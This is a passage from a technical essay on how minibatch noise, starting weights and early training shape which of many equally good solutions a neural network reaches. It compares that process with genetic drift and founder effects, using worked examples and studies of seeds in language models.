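Real steps have a finite length. Suppose the network is at (2, ½), the learning rate is 0.01 and the next example has x = 1. The table shows where a single step takes the network for random errors of +1 and −1.

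| Error ε | New weights | w₁w₂ | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | (2.01, 0.54) | 1.085 | 3.7485 |
| −1 | (1.99, 0.46) | 0.915 | 3.7485 |

The two errors push the weights off the curve in opposite directions, and later gradients pull them back. But both errors reduce C by the same 0.0015. With g₁ and g₂ for the two slopes, one step changes C by

−2η(w₁g₁ − w₂g₂) + η²(g₁² − g₂²)

The first bracket is zero because of the symmetry. The second contains squares, which do not change sign when the noise does, so its effects can add up over many steps even though the noise averages to zero.

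Here the motion has a fixed direction. Substituting the slopes shows that each step multiplies C by 1 − 4η²r²x², so C always moves toward zero as long as the steps are small. Chance determines only how far it moves at each step. At a learning rate of 0.01, C halves in roughly 1,700 steps. It shrinks because each weight's slope is proportional to the other weight, so the smaller weight gets the larger random changes and its square grows faster.

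Ziyin and colleagues derived a general equation for this effect. Let B be the batch size, Σ the covariance matrix of the gradient noise from a single example, and t the time, with 1/η steps to a unit. For a quantity C that gradient flow would conserve,

dC/dt = (η/2B) Tr[Σ∇²C]

where ∇²C is the matrix of second derivatives of C and Tr adds up the diagonal entries. For a ReLU neuron, C is the sum of the squared incoming weights (including the bias) minus the sum of the squared outgoing weights. The equation then becomes

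dC/dt = (η/B)(V_in − V_out)

where V_in and V_out are the total noise variances of the incoming and outgoing weights. Weight decay adds a term −2λC, which pulls C toward zero.

Without weight decay, the motion stops where V_in = V_out, which happens at only one point along the curve that rescaling traces out. Rescaling multiplies the incoming weights by α and divides the outgoing weights by α. This divides the incoming weights' gradients by α and multiplies the outgoing weights' gradients by α, so it divides V_in by α² and multiplies V_out by α². The difference V_in − V_out therefore falls steadily as α rises, and it reaches zero when α⁴ equals the ratio V_in/V_out before rescaling. In the identity example, V_in is 1 and V_out is 16 at (2, ½), so α = ½ and the balance point is (1, 1). The noise pushes the weights toward the balance point from either side.

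Within each branch of the curve, the balance point does not depend on where the weights started. But α is always positive, so rescaling can't move the weights from one branch to the other, and the starting branch determines whether the network ends at (1, 1) or (−1, −1).

### When a balance point exists

The theorem of Ziyin and colleagues covers what they call exponential symmetries, such as rescaling a neuron or multiplying one matrix by an invertible matrix and the next by its inverse. It guarantees a single balance point as long as the noise and weight-decay terms don't vanish, but that point can be infinitely far away, as it is for layers that normalise their output to a standard size. Multiplying all the weights of such a layer by the same number changes nothing, so the gradient is always at right angles to the line from the origin to the weights. A straight step in that direction always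 ends further from the origin, so without weight decay the weights keep growing.

The noise can also disappear if a network fits every training example exactly, because the gradient on each example is then zero and the weights stay where they are on the equal-loss set. Ziyin and colleagues consider this case irrelevant to large language models, which have far more training text than they could fit exactly. The case matters more for small networks trained to near-zero loss on a small table of sums.

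Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Broken scale symmetries in undercomplete linear autoencoders*, found a case in which the noise acts on only one of the network's two sets of weights. An autoencoder compresses its input with one set, the encoder, and reconstructs it with the other, the decoder. If the compressed version is too small to hold everything, some error remains even in the best network. That error lies entirely in directions that the decoder can't produce, so the encoder's gradient is exactly zero on every batch, but the decoder's is not. The decoder weights therefore keep growing while the encoder weights shrink.

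The growth increases the curvature of the loss until the training steps begin to overshoot. In the simulations, the growth stopped when the learning rate times the largest curvature reached about 2, the usual stability limit for gradient descent. The scale of the final weights therefore depended on the learning rate. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth report preliminary signs of the same growth in ReLU autoencoders.

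The same balance theorem applies in principle to full-batch training, which also takes finite steps, but its gradient vanishes once the weights reach the equal-loss set, so little moves them further. Ziyin and colleagues trained a two-layer linear network with both methods from the same starting point. SGD reached the predicted balance, while full-batch training ended more than ten times as far from it. In a nonlinear network that had to copy 40 numbers, SGD produced the predicted pattern of activity in the hidden layer, while full-batch training produced a different one.

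### The entropic loss

Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, describe the same push in a way that doesn't require finding a conserved quantity for each symmetry. A gradient step goes straight, whereas the smooth path of gradient flow would bend as the slope changes. To a good approximation, a finite step on one loss lands where a smooth path would on a slightly different loss. Averaging the difference over minibatches gives the entropic loss,

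F = L + (η/4) E‖g_B‖²

where L is the ordinary loss, g_B is the gradient on a minibatch and E is the average over minibatches. The name comes from thermodynamics, since the extra term reflects how far a training step is from being reversible. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang call the resulting push an entropic force.

L is constant on the equal-loss set, so only the second term varies. In the identity example, the expected squared gradient on the curve is 4(w₁² + 1/w₁²).

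| Weights | Average loss | Expected squared gradient |
|---|---|---|
| (4, ¼) | 1 | 64.25 |
| (2, ½) | 1 | 17 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 8 |
| (½, 2) | 1 | 17 |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | 8 |

At a learning rate of 0.01 with one example per step, the entropic loss is 1.0425 at (2, ½) and 1.02 at (1, 1). The difference is small, but nothing along the curve counteracts it.

When Ziyin, Xu and Chuang lowered the learning rate partway through training an ordinary image network, the gradients grew. This fits the entropic account, because the entropic term is proportional to the learning rate, so a lower rate penalises large gradients less. The growth would be surprising if training only lowered the loss.

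They also proved that the push can make networks more alike. If two deep linear networks are trained on versions of the same task, and each reaches the minimum of its entropic loss without weight decay, then every hidden layer in one matches every hidden layer in the other, up to a rotation and an overall change of scale. This holds even if the networks have different starting weights and different numbers of layers. Minimizing the ordinary loss alone would allow endless pairs of networks whose layers don't match. In experiments, six-layer networks trained on differently transformed images of digits developed closely matching layers, which there would be no reason to expect if noise only made the weights wander.

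### Learning the identity with more than one number

Arditi and colleagues used the entropic loss to predict what happens when the input is a list of numbers and each layer is a matrix. Each layer adds a learned correction to its input, so the simplest solution is to set every correction to zero. But any invertible first layer can also give a perfect network if the second layer undoes it.

If the random errors in the targets are equally strong in every direction, the theory predicts that the first layer will rotate or reflect the data without stretching it, and that the second layer will undo this. In 16 runs with lists of 16 numbers, the learned layers were close to this form. Different runs learned different rotations because the entropic term is the same for all rotations. With weight decay, the layers moved close to the zero-correction solution.

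Unequal errors lead to a more specific prediction. Suppose the first layer stretches a direction by a factor of a, the second shrinks it by the same factor, and the error in that direction has variance v. The first layer's gradient depends on the error after it has passed back through the second layer, which contributes v/a². The second layer's gradient depends on the stretched input, which contributes a². The entropic term is thus proportional to

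a² + v/a²

which is smallest when a⁴ = v. With variances scaled to average 1, a direction whose error variance is 4 should be stretched by 1.41, and one whose variance is 1/16 should shrink by half.

The trained networks followed this fourth-root law closely. Across nine combinations of learning rate and batch size, the relative error of the predicted matrix was between 0.5 and 4.8 per cent, compared with 58.5 per cent when the first layer was assumed to do nothing. Weight decay pulled the stretch factors toward 1, as predicted, but they did not reach it. In networks with three to five layers, only the first and last layers had unequal stretch factors.

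Writing each matrix of corrections as a product of two matrices, AB, changes the gradients but not which functions the network can compute. The gradient of A is proportional to B and the gradient of B is proportional to A, so both gradients vanish when A and B are zero. The theory therefore predicts that the corrections will disappear even without weight decay. After 800,000 steps, the corrections in the factored linear networks were about 0.2 per cent as large as the input, compared with 91 per cent in the ordinary ones. Networks with ReLU neurons behaved similarly.

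These results are impressive for a theory with no adjustable constants, though the setting was favourable. Every step used fresh examples, the learning rate was constant, and the targets always contained random errors, so the noise never died away. Arditi and colleagues did not test momentum or optimisers that adapt the step size to each weight, and they did not prove that SGD reaches the minimum of the entropic loss. When the inputs and the errors varied most along different, non-perpendicular directions, the learned matrices were further from the prediction, and smaller learning rates did not remove the gap.

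### A slow second phase of training

Exact symmetries account for only part of the equal-loss set. Much of the freedom that Lanzillotta and Hofmann measured depends on the data, so the symmetry argument doesn't cover it. In *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, Li, Wang and Arora (2021) analysed motion along the equal-loss set in general, assuming the set is smooth and the learning rate is very small.

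Imagine the set as the floor of a valley, with u as the position along the floor and v as the distance from it. Let the loss be ½k(u)v², where k(u) is the steepness of the walls at that point. The slope along the valley is then

½k′(u)v²

where k′(u) is the rate at which the walls get steeper. On the floor itself v is zero, so there is no push. Noise keeps knocking the weights up the walls, however. The displacement v averages to zero, but v² does not, so the slope along the valley consistently pushes the weights toward places where the walls are less steep.

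This push is weak. The average of v² is proportional to the learning rate η, and each step multiplies the slope by η again, so the movement per step is proportional to η². Training therefore takes on the order of 1/η steps to reach the equal-loss set, then on the order of 1/η² steps to move a substantial distance along it. In the identity example, when training starts near (2, ½) with a learning rate of 0.01, the distance from the curve halves in about 8 steps and the imbalance C halves in about 1,700. At a learning rate of 0.001, the figures are about 80 and 170,000. Larger batches slow the movement along the set further because their gradients are less noisy.

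A run can therefore stop long before it reaches a balance point. Its position on the equal-loss set then still depends on where it first reached that set, even if the noise would eventually have removed this dependence.

Researchers first proved much of this for label noise, a fresh random error added to the correct answers at every step. In 2020 Guy Blanc and colleagues showed that label noise lowers the sharpness of the loss, measured as the sum of its curvatures in all directions. Their analysis covered only about η^(−1.6) steps, too few for the weights to move far. In 2021 Alex Damian and colleagues joined many such short stretches. Li and colleagues then described the whole motion over 1/η² steps and allowed any kind of noise.

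The theory's general equation includes both random and directed motion. If the noise has a component along the equal-loss set, the weights wander while also moving in a preferred direction. In the special case where a network fits every example and the only noise comes from the labels, each gradient is perpendicular to the equal-loss set, as it is with an exact symmetry. The random motion then disappears and only the directed motion remains.

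Sets of weights with equal training loss can perform very differently on new data, so the direction in which noise pushes the weights can matter. Li and colleagues studied a simple model with d inputs, only κ of which affect the answer. With label noise, the model found the right answer from about κ ln d examples, even when its starting weights were large. Full-batch training from large starting weights needed a number of examples proportional to d.

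Noise does not always lead to flatter solutions. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) argues that SGD moves toward the settings with the smallest gradient fluctuations, which need not be the flattest. In the identity task, equal errors in every direction lead to the flattest solutions, while unequal errors can lead to sharper ones. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), a review, also warns against treating the results on label noise as evidence of a universal tendency toward flatness. The effect of noise also depends on the optimiser. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) extends the analysis to Adam, a common optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, and finds that it reduces a different measure of sharpness.

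The noise may also limit movement between trained networks. Low-loss paths connect many of them, but *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) reports that networks placed partway along such a path moved back toward its ends, even where this raised the loss. A network therefore won't necessarily drift along a path of nearly equal loss.

### Is the push a hidden objective?

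This explanation would be adaptationist only if smaller gradients brought some benefit, and they do nothing for the outputs of a network that already computes the right function. A closer biological parallel than adaptation is the robustness that builds up in large populations without benefiting any individual during its life. Training can still be read as minimising the entropic loss instead of the ordinary one, and Ziyin, Xu and Chuang encourage this reading when they write that the effective entropy reveals "what the system is implicitly optimizing". The reading has some force wherever the entropic loss predicts the outcome, but the supposed objective depends on the learning rate, the batch size and whether a matrix is written as a product. Training also does not always minimise such a quantity. SGD missed the minimum in some of Arditi and colleagues' experiments, and the undercomplete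 autoencoder has no minimum to reach. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* describes a further possibility, in which the weights keep circulating after the loss has levelled off because the combined effect of gradient and noise is not the slope of any single function.

### What the noise leaves undecided

Ziyin, Xu and Chuang proved that the only continuous symmetries the entropic loss can retain are those that preserve the overall size of the weights, such as rotations. Swapping two neurons also leaves the entropic loss unchanged. The noise can therefore determine the balance between a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, but not which neuron performs which function.

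This complicates the search for a neural-network counterpart to synonymous mutations. Minibatch training pushes the scale of a ReLU neuron toward a balance point, so rescaling is a weaker candidate than it seemed. Rotations would be a safer choice in networks where they leave the loss unchanged. Arditi and colleagues cite earlier work by Pashakhanloo and Koulakov, who found that a linear autoencoder with weight decay wandered among rotated versions of the same solution.

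This mechanism also seems unable to explain which frequencies the clock-face networks use. The relabelling that turns one frequency into another does not change the average squared gradient over the full table of sums, so it does not change the entropic loss either. Noise might still affect how many frequencies a network keeps, but it cannot favour frequency 14 over frequency 15. Nanda and colleagues' main run also had no minibatch noise.

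## Starting weights and early training as what decides

Nanda and colleagues' main run had no randomness after the starting weights and training sums were chosen, so repeating it from the same start should have produced the same five frequencies. The second alternative to genetic drift extends this idea to ordinary training. It holds that the random starting weights and the first training steps determine which of the equally good solutions the network reaches, and that later noise has little effect on the outcome.

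### Founders and frozen accidents

When a few individuals start a new population, it has only the gene variants they happened to carry. The biologist Ernst Mayr named this the founder effect in 1942. Suppose a variant makes up 1 per cent of the gene copies on a mainland, and ten individuals carrying 20 copies between them settle an island. The chance that at least one of these copies is the variant is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18 per cent. If one is, the variant makes up at least 5 per cent of the island's copies. Ellis–van Creveld syndrome, a rare form of dwarfism, is unusually common among the Amish of Lancaster County, Pennsylvania. Geneticists traced it to a couple who arrived in 1744.

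The founder effect is genetic drift concentrated in a single draw. In Kimura's theory, the draw repeats every generation, so the population keeps changing. If a founding population grows quickly, further drift is weak and the chance result of the first draw can last a very long time.

In 1968, Francis Crick proposed a stronger kind of permanence, which he called a frozen accident. Nearly all organisms share the same genetic code, in which three-letter sequences stand for the building blocks of proteins. Crick suggested that some of these assignments began as accidents. Once many proteins depended on an assignment, changing it would have altered all of them, which would usually be lethal. The code is not completely frozen, since mitochondria and some microbes use slightly different versions. The standard code limits the damage from errors better than most random codes would, which suggests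 that selection played some part.

A founder's variant can still disappear later, but a frozen accident persists because other things have come to depend on it. The adding network's five frequencies are closer to a frozen accident, because deleting any one of them raises the loss.

### How a head start decides

A clock of 59 numbers has 29 possible frequencies, and a random embedding contains all of them at roughly similar strengths. Three to five of them survive training. To test whether the starting strengths predict which ones, Ding and colleagues trained 50 networks from each of ten random embeddings, changing the random weights in the later layers and the selection of training sums each time. Frequencies that were stronger in the starting embedding survived more often, with a correlation of 0.85.

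They then changed the strength of one frequency before training. The frequency almost always survived when they raised its strength far above the average, and rarely when they lowered it far below. Starting strength is therefore a cause of survival, but not the only one, since different frequencies could survive from the same embedding.

Frequencies that grew fastest, or shrank least, in the first four steps were also more likely to survive. A simple classifier using strength and growth at step 4 separated survivors from losers with 83.8 per cent accuracy. But only about four of the 29 frequencies survived, so always predicting failure would be right 86 per cent of the time. The classifier's accuracy therefore means little unless the test included similar numbers of survivors and losers.

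A small example shows how a head start can turn into a win. Suppose a network's output is the sum of two contributions, and the task requires the sum to be 1. Each contribution is the product of three weights, one per layer. Let the three weights of the first contribution all equal u, and those of the second all equal v. Every setting with u³ + v³ = 1 then has zero loss. If the loss is half the squared error and the steps are tiny, training follows

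du/dt = u²e and dv/dt = v²e

where e = 1 − u³ − v³ is the remaining error. It follows that 1/u and 1/v fall at the same rate, so the difference between them never changes. If u starts at 0.10 and v at 0.08, that difference is 12.5 − 10 = 2.5. Training ends near u = 0.99 and v = 0.29, where the first contribution supplies about 98 per cent of the output. At the start it was only twice as large as the second. If the starting values were swapped, the second contribution would win and the loss would still be zero.

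In the earlier example with p + q = 1, both parts grew at the same speed and ended up about equal. Here a contribution grows faster the larger it already is, so a small lead widens.

Ding and colleagues also fitted equations to the competition. They began with the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use for predators and prey and which multiply the numbers of two species together. These had too many adjustable constants to give stable predictions, and a simpler version without the products worked well:

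dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ + bᵢ

Here xᵢ is the strength of frequency i, and aᵢⱼ measures how frequency j affects it, with positive values when j helps i and negative values when they compete. The fits contained both kinds of pair, and most of the constants could be zero. However, each run had its own constants, so the equations describe a past competition but do not predict the winner of a new one.

Weight decay creates much of the competition. Without it, all the frequencies survived and the network failed on new sums. As Ding and colleagues increased the decay, fewer frequencies survived.

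No frequency is better in general, but some suit a particular starting point better than others. Ding and colleagues trained a network, noted its two strongest frequencies, and then trained again from an embedding with every other frequency removed. The network reached a loss of about 10⁻⁷ with those two alone. When they kept two random frequencies instead, training was harder and the network ended with at least three frequencies, including some that had started at zero.

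The frequencies that win have an advantage only during training, because they are already strong or grow quickly while the network's error is still large. This is not random drift, since a measurable property of the network at the start predicts the winners before any random steps could add up. It is also not selection for lower final loss, since the relabelling argument implies that other frequencies could have reached practically the same loss from a different start.

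### Copying a network partway through training

If early training decides the outcome, there should be a point after which randomness in training no longer changes it. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues looked for that point in image-recognition networks. They trained a network for k steps, made two copies, and finished training each with a different random data order and different random changes to the images. They measured the error along the straight line between the two sets of final weights. If the error rose by less than 2 percentage points, they counted the copies as ending in the same region.

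| Network | Images | When the copies start to end in the same region | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Handwritten digits | From the start | 0% |
| VGG-16 | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | Large photographs (ImageNet) | Pass 28 through the data | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | Large photographs (ImageNet) | Pass 18 through the data | 20% |

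The starting weights alone did not determine the region, except in LeNet. When Frankle and colleagues copied the other networks before the first step, the error at points between the finished copies rose to the level of random guessing. The early batches therefore helped determine where training ended, and in the ImageNet networks they continued to do so for up to a fifth of the run.

Copies made later also have less time to separate, which could have produced the same pattern. Frankle and colleagues ruled this out for ResNet-20 and VGG-16 by training every copy for the full number of steps, whatever the value of k, and getting indistinguishable results. The figures in the table are for test images. On the training images, ResNet-50 settled later, and Inception-v3 did not settle within the range they tested.

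Two copies in the same region can still have different weights. The experiment shows that late noise does not move these networks to a different region, but not how far they move within one. The straight-line test is also strict, because curved low-loss paths connect many networks that fail it.

Frankle and colleagues exposed their copies to different noise throughout the rest of training. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) instead made one small change to one copy and then trained both on identical batches. In a ResNet-20, changing a single weight at the start of training could send the copies to different regions. The same small changes had much less effect when made 0.5 per cent of the way through training. Halfway through, only very large changes, about 10 per cent of the scale of the starting weights, had any effect.

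Reordering the neurons did not lower the barriers between Kwok and colleagues' networks. The activity in their later layers also differed, so the copies had probably not learned the same solution with its neurons in a different order. A slower increase in the learning rate at the start, larger batches, and wider, shallower networks all reduced the sensitivity, but none eliminated it.

These results support the claim that early training matters most, but they make the starting weights a less useful explanation. If changing one weight among hundreds of thousands changes the outcome, the starting weights determine the result only in the way that the exact throw determines how a die lands. Ding and colleagues' result explains more, because one simple property of the starting weights indicates which frequencies are likely to remain after training.

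### Training without minibatch noise

Removing the noise altogether tests more directly whether it is necessary for training. In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-18 using all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images at every step.

| Training method | Steps | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| Batches of 128 images | 117,000 | 95.70% |
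| All images, same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| All images, longer training | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| The same, with a limit on gradient size | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| The same, with a penalty on gradients and a higher learning rate | 3,000 | 95.68% |

These runs still made random changes to the images. When Geiping and colleagues replaced those changes with a fixed set of ten altered versions of each image, training without any randomness reached 95.11 per cent accuracy, compared with 95.20 per cent for minibatch training on the same set.

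The final improvement came from a penalty on the average squared gradient of small blocks of images, the same kind of term that distinguishes the entropic loss from the ordinary loss. Geiping and colleagues therefore removed the random part of the noise but explicitly added back its directed push. Their result shows that a network can reach high accuracy without random steps, but the push may still matter, and the two methods could reach equal accuracy while favouring different loss-neutral features.

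Large language models usually see most of their training text only once, which changes the effect of minibatch noise. *Beyond Implicit Bias* (Vyas, Morwani and colleagues, 2023) compared batch sizes in two image networks and in GPT-2 small. When the data repeated many times, small batches eventually produced better networks. When the data were fresh, or nearly so, large batches always gave lower loss after the same number of steps.

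Vyas and colleagues then reduced the noise in a GPT-2 small run by raising the batch size from 64 to 512 after 60 per cent of training. The loss quickly dropped and then followed the same curve as a run that had used large batches throughout, but shifted in time. They call this shared course the "golden path", which noisy training follows less efficiently.

Vyas and colleagues also compared the networks' predictions on individual examples. Once the noise was gone, a network trained with small batches differed from a large-batch network about as much as two large-batch networks with different random starts differed from each other. The amount of noise therefore had no lasting effect on the kind of function learned. Networks from different starts still disagreed, however, so the runs did not all learn the same function. Vyas and colleagues add that the simple version of their hypothesis fails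 for the weights themselves, partly because neurons can swap places, and many loss-neutral features are differences of that kind.

### What later training erases

Training can also remove the influence of the starting weights, but it did not in one experiment from *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) varied the overall size of the starting weights in a ResNet-9 and trained it on CIFAR-10 with plain SGD, a low learning rate and batches of 128. Every version got more than 99.5 per cent of the training images right, but accuracy on new images ranged from 85.0 per cent for the smallest starting weights to 58.6 per cent for the largest. Extending training to 5,000 passes through the data left the gap essentially unchanged.

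Under the same conditions, Adam reduced the gap from 26.5 percentage points to 4.3. A well-tuned version of SGD, with a higher learning rate, momentum, weight decay and random changes to the images, eliminated it. Das and colleagues explain this by how fast three effects build up during training. The effect of minibatch noise grows with the sum of η²/B over all steps, where η is the learning rate and B the batch size. The effect of weight decay grows with the sum of λη, and the effect of adapting the step size to each weight, as Adam does, grows with the sum of η. Raising the learning rate tenfold therefore makes the noise effect build up a hundred times as fast and the other two ten times as fast. This fits with there being balance points that do not depend on the starting weights.

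Das and colleagues' result is good evidence against any general claim that networks keep traces of how they started, but it concerns only one property. Training can erase the overall size of the starting weights and still preserve which frequency had a head start, just as an island population can grow to the size of the mainland's and still carry its founders' genes.

The starting scale can also affect which algorithm a network learns. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) describes networks that learn to sort in either one stage or two. Only the two-stage method works on lists longer than those in training. When both layers had very large starting weights, nearly all runs learned the one-stage method. When both had very small starting weights, each method appeared in about half the runs. Between these extremes, the favoured method changed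 unpredictably with the scale. Making one layer's starting weights larger than the other's also influenced which method the network learned.

### Seeds in language models

Most of these experiments used small networks because repeating a large training run is expensive. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 language model training runs to five existing ones, giving ten seeds for each of five model sizes from 14 to 410 million weights. Each seed changed both the starting weights and the order of the data.

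Van der Wal and colleagues measured how often models from different seeds gave the same answers on two sets of multiple-choice science questions, using a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000, and stayed there until training ended at step 143,000. They suspect that the early peak arose because all the models began with the same wrong answers.

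The level of disagreement between seeds thus settled in the first 7 per cent of training, which fits the idea that early training decides the outcome. But individual models kept changing their answers after that, so the early steps had not fixed the answers themselves. Early measurements were also poor predictors. For the 410-million-weight models, van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict final performance reliably from statistics of the weights, although in two runs that went wrong, these statistics became unusual long before the scores fell.

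Differences between seeds can also shrink later in training. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the probabilities that models assign to the next word. Models from different seeds first became more alike, then rapidly diverged, and then slowly reconverged. Larger models reconverged faster, and the smallest did not reconverge at all. Later training can therefore partly reverse a founder effect, which means the effect is not a frozen accident, at least in what the models predict.

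A seed usually controls several random choices, and experiments that separate them give mixed results. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small transformers that reached similar losses but differed greatly in how well they later learned a new task. They then combined the starting weights of ten runs with the data orders of the same ten and found that performance depended on the particular combination. A run's original score did not predict how well its starting weights would do with other data orders, or how well its data order would do with other starting weights.

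Two other studies varied the random choices one at a time. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) used versions of the PolyPythias models that differed only in starting weights or only in data order. The broad pattern of which kinds of text contributed to learning at each stage persisted under either change, though data order may have caused somewhat more variation. *The FID Lottery* (2026) examined an image generator whose training adds random noise to the images. Varying only that noise produced 77 per cent of the usual spread in quality scores between runs, varying only the starting weights 67 per cent, and varying only the data order 51 per cent. Most of the spread from data order came from a few bad runs.

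### Why the course of training matters

If early events can decide a feature, researchers have to look at those events to explain it. Saphra has argued for this since *Interpretability Creationism*. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, Saphra says that small things early in training can direct a model "in ways that it can't recover from".

Saphra's essay *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* gives an example from models trained to fill in missing words. Some attention heads in these models specialise in a grammatical relation, such as the one between a verb and its object. Researchers had shown that removing these heads from finished models did more damage than removing others. Yet across 25 finished models trained from different seeds, the degree of specialisation had no clear relation to the loss or to grammatical ability.

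About 20,000 steps into training, the models' specialisation rose abruptly while the loss dropped, and their grammatical ability jumped soon afterwards. Grammatical ability stayed poor when Saphra and colleagues suppressed the specialisation throughout training, and both jumps came earlier when they encouraged it. But suppressing it only briefly, at the start of training, improved the models' performance.

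A finished model may not show what a part was originally for. Removing the part may do damage even if its original job has disappeared, because other parts have come to depend on it. A part may also look useless now although the network needed it earlier to reach its final solution. Saphra compares such a part to webbing that helps an animal glide before its descendants evolve wings.

Studying several stages of training can also show whether a choice has settled or is still changing. In *Interpretability Creationism*, Saphra describes text classifiers that formed separate clusters depending on their seed. Checkpoints from during training helped test whether one cluster just contained slower runs that would later join the other. Models near the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it, although some others moved to the better cluster.

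Saphra does not claim that every question needs evidence from training. A finished model is enough to show, for example, that a neuron responds to a particular word. Claims about causes require experiments, even when researchers have watched the model train.

The final weights of a network trained to add show which frequencies it kept, but not whether a frequency such as 14 started strong, grew quickly or overtook a stronger one. Weight decay has shrunk the other frequencies almost to zero, so little evidence of their earlier strength remains. The final weights also don't show when the outcome became fixed, because a network whose features settled in the first thousand steps could look exactly like one whose features drifted until the last step. To tell the two apart, researchers need checkpoints saved during training, from which they can train new copies with different noise.

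## Whether minibatch noise is a kind of genetic drift

Genetic drift and minibatch noise both arise because a small random sample rarely matches the population or dataset it is drawn from. If minibatch noise is a kind of genetic drift, Kimura's results should carry over to trained networks, including the result that a neutral variant's chance of spreading to the whole population equals its starting share of that population. Whether minibatch noise qualifies depends partly on what genetic drift is, and philosophers of biology disagree about that.

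### Two definitions of drift

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift*, John Beatty proposed in 1984 to define drift by how the sampling works. A blindfolded person who draws balls from an urn samples them indiscriminately with respect to colour, while someone who picks out the red ones does not. For Beatty, genetic drift is the indiscriminate sampling of parents, or of eggs and sperm, and natural selection is discriminate sampling. Roberta Millstein made this "process view" more exact in 2002 by specifying that heritable physical differences play no causal part in which individuals leave more offspring in drift, but do in selection.

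Denis Walsh, Tim Lewens and André Ariew defended the outcome view, also called the product view, in the same year. On this view, drift is any departure from the result expected from fitness differences, whatever its cause.

Suppose that birds spot yellow snails more easily than brown ones, so that out of 100 of each, about 40 yellow and 60 brown should survive. One year, 55 yellow and 50 brown survive. The birds still hunted by colour, so on the process view this was selection with an unlikely result. On the outcome view, the gap between 55 and 40 is drift. In 2005, Robert Brandon combined the two views by defining drift as a deviation from expected reproduction due to sampling error.

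Biologists have disagreed about whether a process much like minibatch noise counts as drift. In 1949 Sewall Wright counted random fluctuations in the strength of selection as a type of drift. Arthur Cain and John Currey objected in 1963 that this grouped causes with different biological significance, and Wright later adopted their narrower term, "sampling drift". The two causes are hard to tell apart afterwards because, as Millstein points out, the same record of a variant's changing frequency can come from indiscriminate sampling or from selection in a changing environment.

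A minibatch works like a temporary environment. A batch with many night-time photographs favours weights that do well on dark images, and the next batch may favour something else. Training draws the examples without regard to the weights, but it changes each weight according to that weight's effect on the loss on those examples. On the process view, minibatch noise is therefore fluctuating selection rather than genetic drift. On the outcome view it can count as drift, because each step differs randomly from the average step. However, this requires extending the definition somewhat, since it refers to births and deaths, and a single network has neither.

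### The two kinds of noise compared

Here θ denotes all the weights, and B, η and Σ are, as before, the batch size, the learning rate and the covariance of single-example gradients. If training draws examples independently, the random part of one step has covariance η²Σ(θ)/B.

| | Genetic drift | Minibatch noise |
|---|---|---|
| What the process samples | Gene copies or organisms | Training examples |
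| What changes | The share p of a variant in a population | One set of weights θ |
| Variance of the random change per step | p(1 − p)/2N | η²Σ(θ)/B |
| Does it depend on what the variant or weight does? | No | Yes |
| When it stops | One variant reaches fixation | All examples give the same gradient, as when the network fits every one exactly |
| What can restart it | A new mutation or a migrant | New data, or a change in the weights that brings back disagreement |

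The main difference is that p(1 − p) depends only on how common the variant is, while Σ(θ) measures how much the gradient varies between examples. For instance, let the loss on an example be ½(w − a)², where a is the value of the weight w that minimizes it. If half the examples have a = 1 and half have a = −1, their gradients at any w are w − 1 and w + 1, which have a variance of 1. With a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 100, the noise then moves w by about 0.001 per step. If all the examples have a = 1, there is no noise, even while w is still far from 1.

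Fixation has no direct counterpart in training, because a network has only one version of each weight at a time. The weights stop moving when the network fits every example exactly, but there were no other versions to lose.

The nearest thing to fixation is a neuron whose incoming and outgoing weights have all reached zero. The slope of each of these weights is then zero on every example, so gradient training can't revive the neuron. Noise can push a neuron towards this state, but it does not behave like neutral sampling when it does so. Take a simple neuron with one incoming and one outgoing weight, both equal to u, which multiplies its input x by u². If the loss is half the squared error and r is the error that remains, a step on one example multiplies u by 1 + ηrx. Suppose that rx averages 0.02, so that the task slightly favours a larger neuron, but varies between examples with a standard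 deviation of 1. At a learning rate of 0.1, the average change in the logarithm of u is about

0.1 × 0.02 − ½ × 0.1² = −0.003

While the neuron is small, its weights therefore typically halve about every 230 steps, even though the average gradient would make them grow. A neutral variant has no tendency to become rarer or more common, so one that makes up half the gene copies is as likely to reach fixation as to disappear.

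### Frank's quasi-population

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, defends a closer relationship between training and evolution. The argument starts from an equation by George Price, which divides the change in a population's average trait into two parts:

change in average θ = Cov(w, θ) + E(wΔθ)

Here θ is the trait and w is relative fitness. The covariance measures the effect of some individuals reproducing more than others, and the second term measures the effect of differences between parents and offspring. If body weight has a variance of 4 and each extra gram raises relative fitness by 0.1, selection increases the average weight by 0.4 grams in a generation.

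Frank rewrites this as a general law of learning:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

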